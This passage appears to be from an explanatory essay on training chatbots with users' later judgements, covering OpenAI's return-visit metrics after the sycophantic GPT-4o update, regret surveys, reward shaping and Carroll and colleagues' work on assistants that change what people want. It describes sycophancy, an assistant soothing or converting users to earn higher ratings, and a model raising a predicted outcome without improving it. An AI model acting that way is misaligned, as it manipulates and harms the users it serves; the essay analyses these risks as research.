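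OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It also says OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, the company was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. The statement doesn't describe the new measures or say how much weight OpenAI gives them when they conflict with return visits.

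Return visits, supposedly a longer-term signal than immediate preference, also favored that sycophantic update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that the rate of daily and weekly returns had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. According to four employees, people who tested the update preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the version the company restored was also too flattering.

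In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. New customers can also raise that number, and a business goal is not a training reward. But the goal shows that return visits still mattered to OpenAI two months after it promised better measures of usefulness.

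Stray and colleagues warn of a similar pattern in recommender systems, where optimizing for time spent instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Training a language model on return visits instead of thumbs-up ratings could likewise reduce empty praise in single answers but reward behavior that makes people dependent on the model.

### Late, rare and hard to trace

Asking about regret avoids that problem but yields far less data. Suppose 30% of people regret a decision after one style of advice and 28% after another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study needs about 8,000 reports for each style. If one user in 20 answers the follow-up question, a company has to survey about 320,000 people in total. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so OpenAI could do this, but a small laboratory couldn't.

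That calculation compares two styles of advice, but to train a model, developers need to know which replies to encourage. Someone who regrets quitting a job may have discussed the decision with friends and in 40 conversations with a chatbot. Penalizing the chatbot's replies in all 40 would also discourage the advice to wait that it gave in one of them.

Anderson and colleagues suggest combining their outcome predictor with a technique called potential-based shaping, in which each reply earns the change in the predicted outcome. If $\Phi_t$ is the prediction after reply $t$, $\Phi_0$ is the prediction before the first reply and $R$ is the actual outcome, the rewards for $n$ replies add up to

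$$(\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + \dots + (\Phi_n - \Phi_{n-1}) + (R - \Phi_n) = R - \Phi_0$$

The intermediate predictions cancel, so the best strategy is still the one with the best actual outcome, but feedback now arrives after every reply. The method works only if someone eventually observes $R$. For users who never report back, the developer would have to use the last prediction instead, and the chatbot could learn to raise the prediction without improving the outcome. Surrogate indices, which also predict late outcomes from early signs, carry the same risk.

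Privacy concerns make the reports even rarer. BITE requests consent each time, for a stated period. Most participants were comfortable with this, but three of the eight wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. People with the most painful outcomes may be the least willing to share them, so even a careful system could underestimate harm.

### When the model changes what people want

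A later judgement is also a poor standard if the model has shaped the person who makes it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. She asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for junk food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging does, so it soothes them, and she ends up eating badly but content. If someone asks her a year later, she will give the assistant the highest rating.

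Ordinary training assumes one fixed reward function, but Carroll and colleagues let the reward depend on the person's current state of mind, $\theta_t$. A system that tries to satisfy people at every step then maximizes

$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ is what the system does. The system's actions can change $\theta_t$, so it can earn more by making people easier to satisfy. In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would rate the first one −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who rates each further one +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, converting Bob pays off from the third step on.

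Looking further ahead increases the reward for influencing people, which is a difficulty for the timing view. Carroll and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, maximizing people's satisfaction over a long enough period always creates an incentive to influence them. A shorter period removes some of these incentives but can create others.

Judging a model by its user's original preferences isn't safe either. A therapy chatbot trained that way would keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that its user endorsed at the start, even if he would have come to question them, and it would favor keeping him as he is. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whether the earlier or later self's judgement counts. Each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system should do nothing in many situations.

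RLHS doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that the customer's preferences stay fixed. The assumption is harmless when someone needs an 8K television, since persuasion can't change the television's resolution. It may not hold for advice about friendships or beliefs, which can change what people want. In those cases, a developer could at least record what people wanted before the conversation and investigate any large change.

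### Whether hindsight would restore variety

Training on later judgements can make a model more truthful where events expose a false claim. Liang and colleagues also found some improvement outside the shop. On a set of tests for made-up information, the original Llama 3 model averaged 0.44, the RLHF version 0.43 and the hindsight version 0.50. A measure of sycophancy fell only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better). However, people never test many of their false beliefs, such as the belief that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon.

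There is less reason to hope that training on later judgements would improve variety, since the usual objective would still favor the highest-scoring answer. It could even reduce variety further. Suppose 60% of people prefer recipe A to recipe B after reading both, but 80% prefer it after cooking both. At β = 0.5, with both recipes equally likely before training, switching to the later judgements would raise A's share of the answers from 69% to 94%. Most people would get the recipe they prefer, but the 20% who prefer B would get it only 6% of the time.

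Later judgements can reveal repetition when the repetition itself causes a bad outcome, but ordinary training may still respond badly. Suppose a cover letter gets an interview 30% of the time when few applicants use it and 10% when everybody does. If the model gives everyone letter A, the later reports will show A failing and the rarely used letter B succeeding. The next version will shift applicants to B until recruiters tire of it too, because the reward is assigned to the letter without accounting for how many people sent it. A simulation that follows one applicant at a time would not show even the first failure.

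A developer could instead ask people to judge a month of answers together. A reader who has had ten stories about Dr. Amelia could then report the repetition, and training could favor more varied sets of answers. Neither RLHS nor BITE does this. Liang and colleagues didn't measure variety with RLHS, and BITE's questions cover one conversation at a time. Monthly ratings wouldn't show whether different users get similar answers, so developers would still need diversity-aware training to reduce that kind of repetition.
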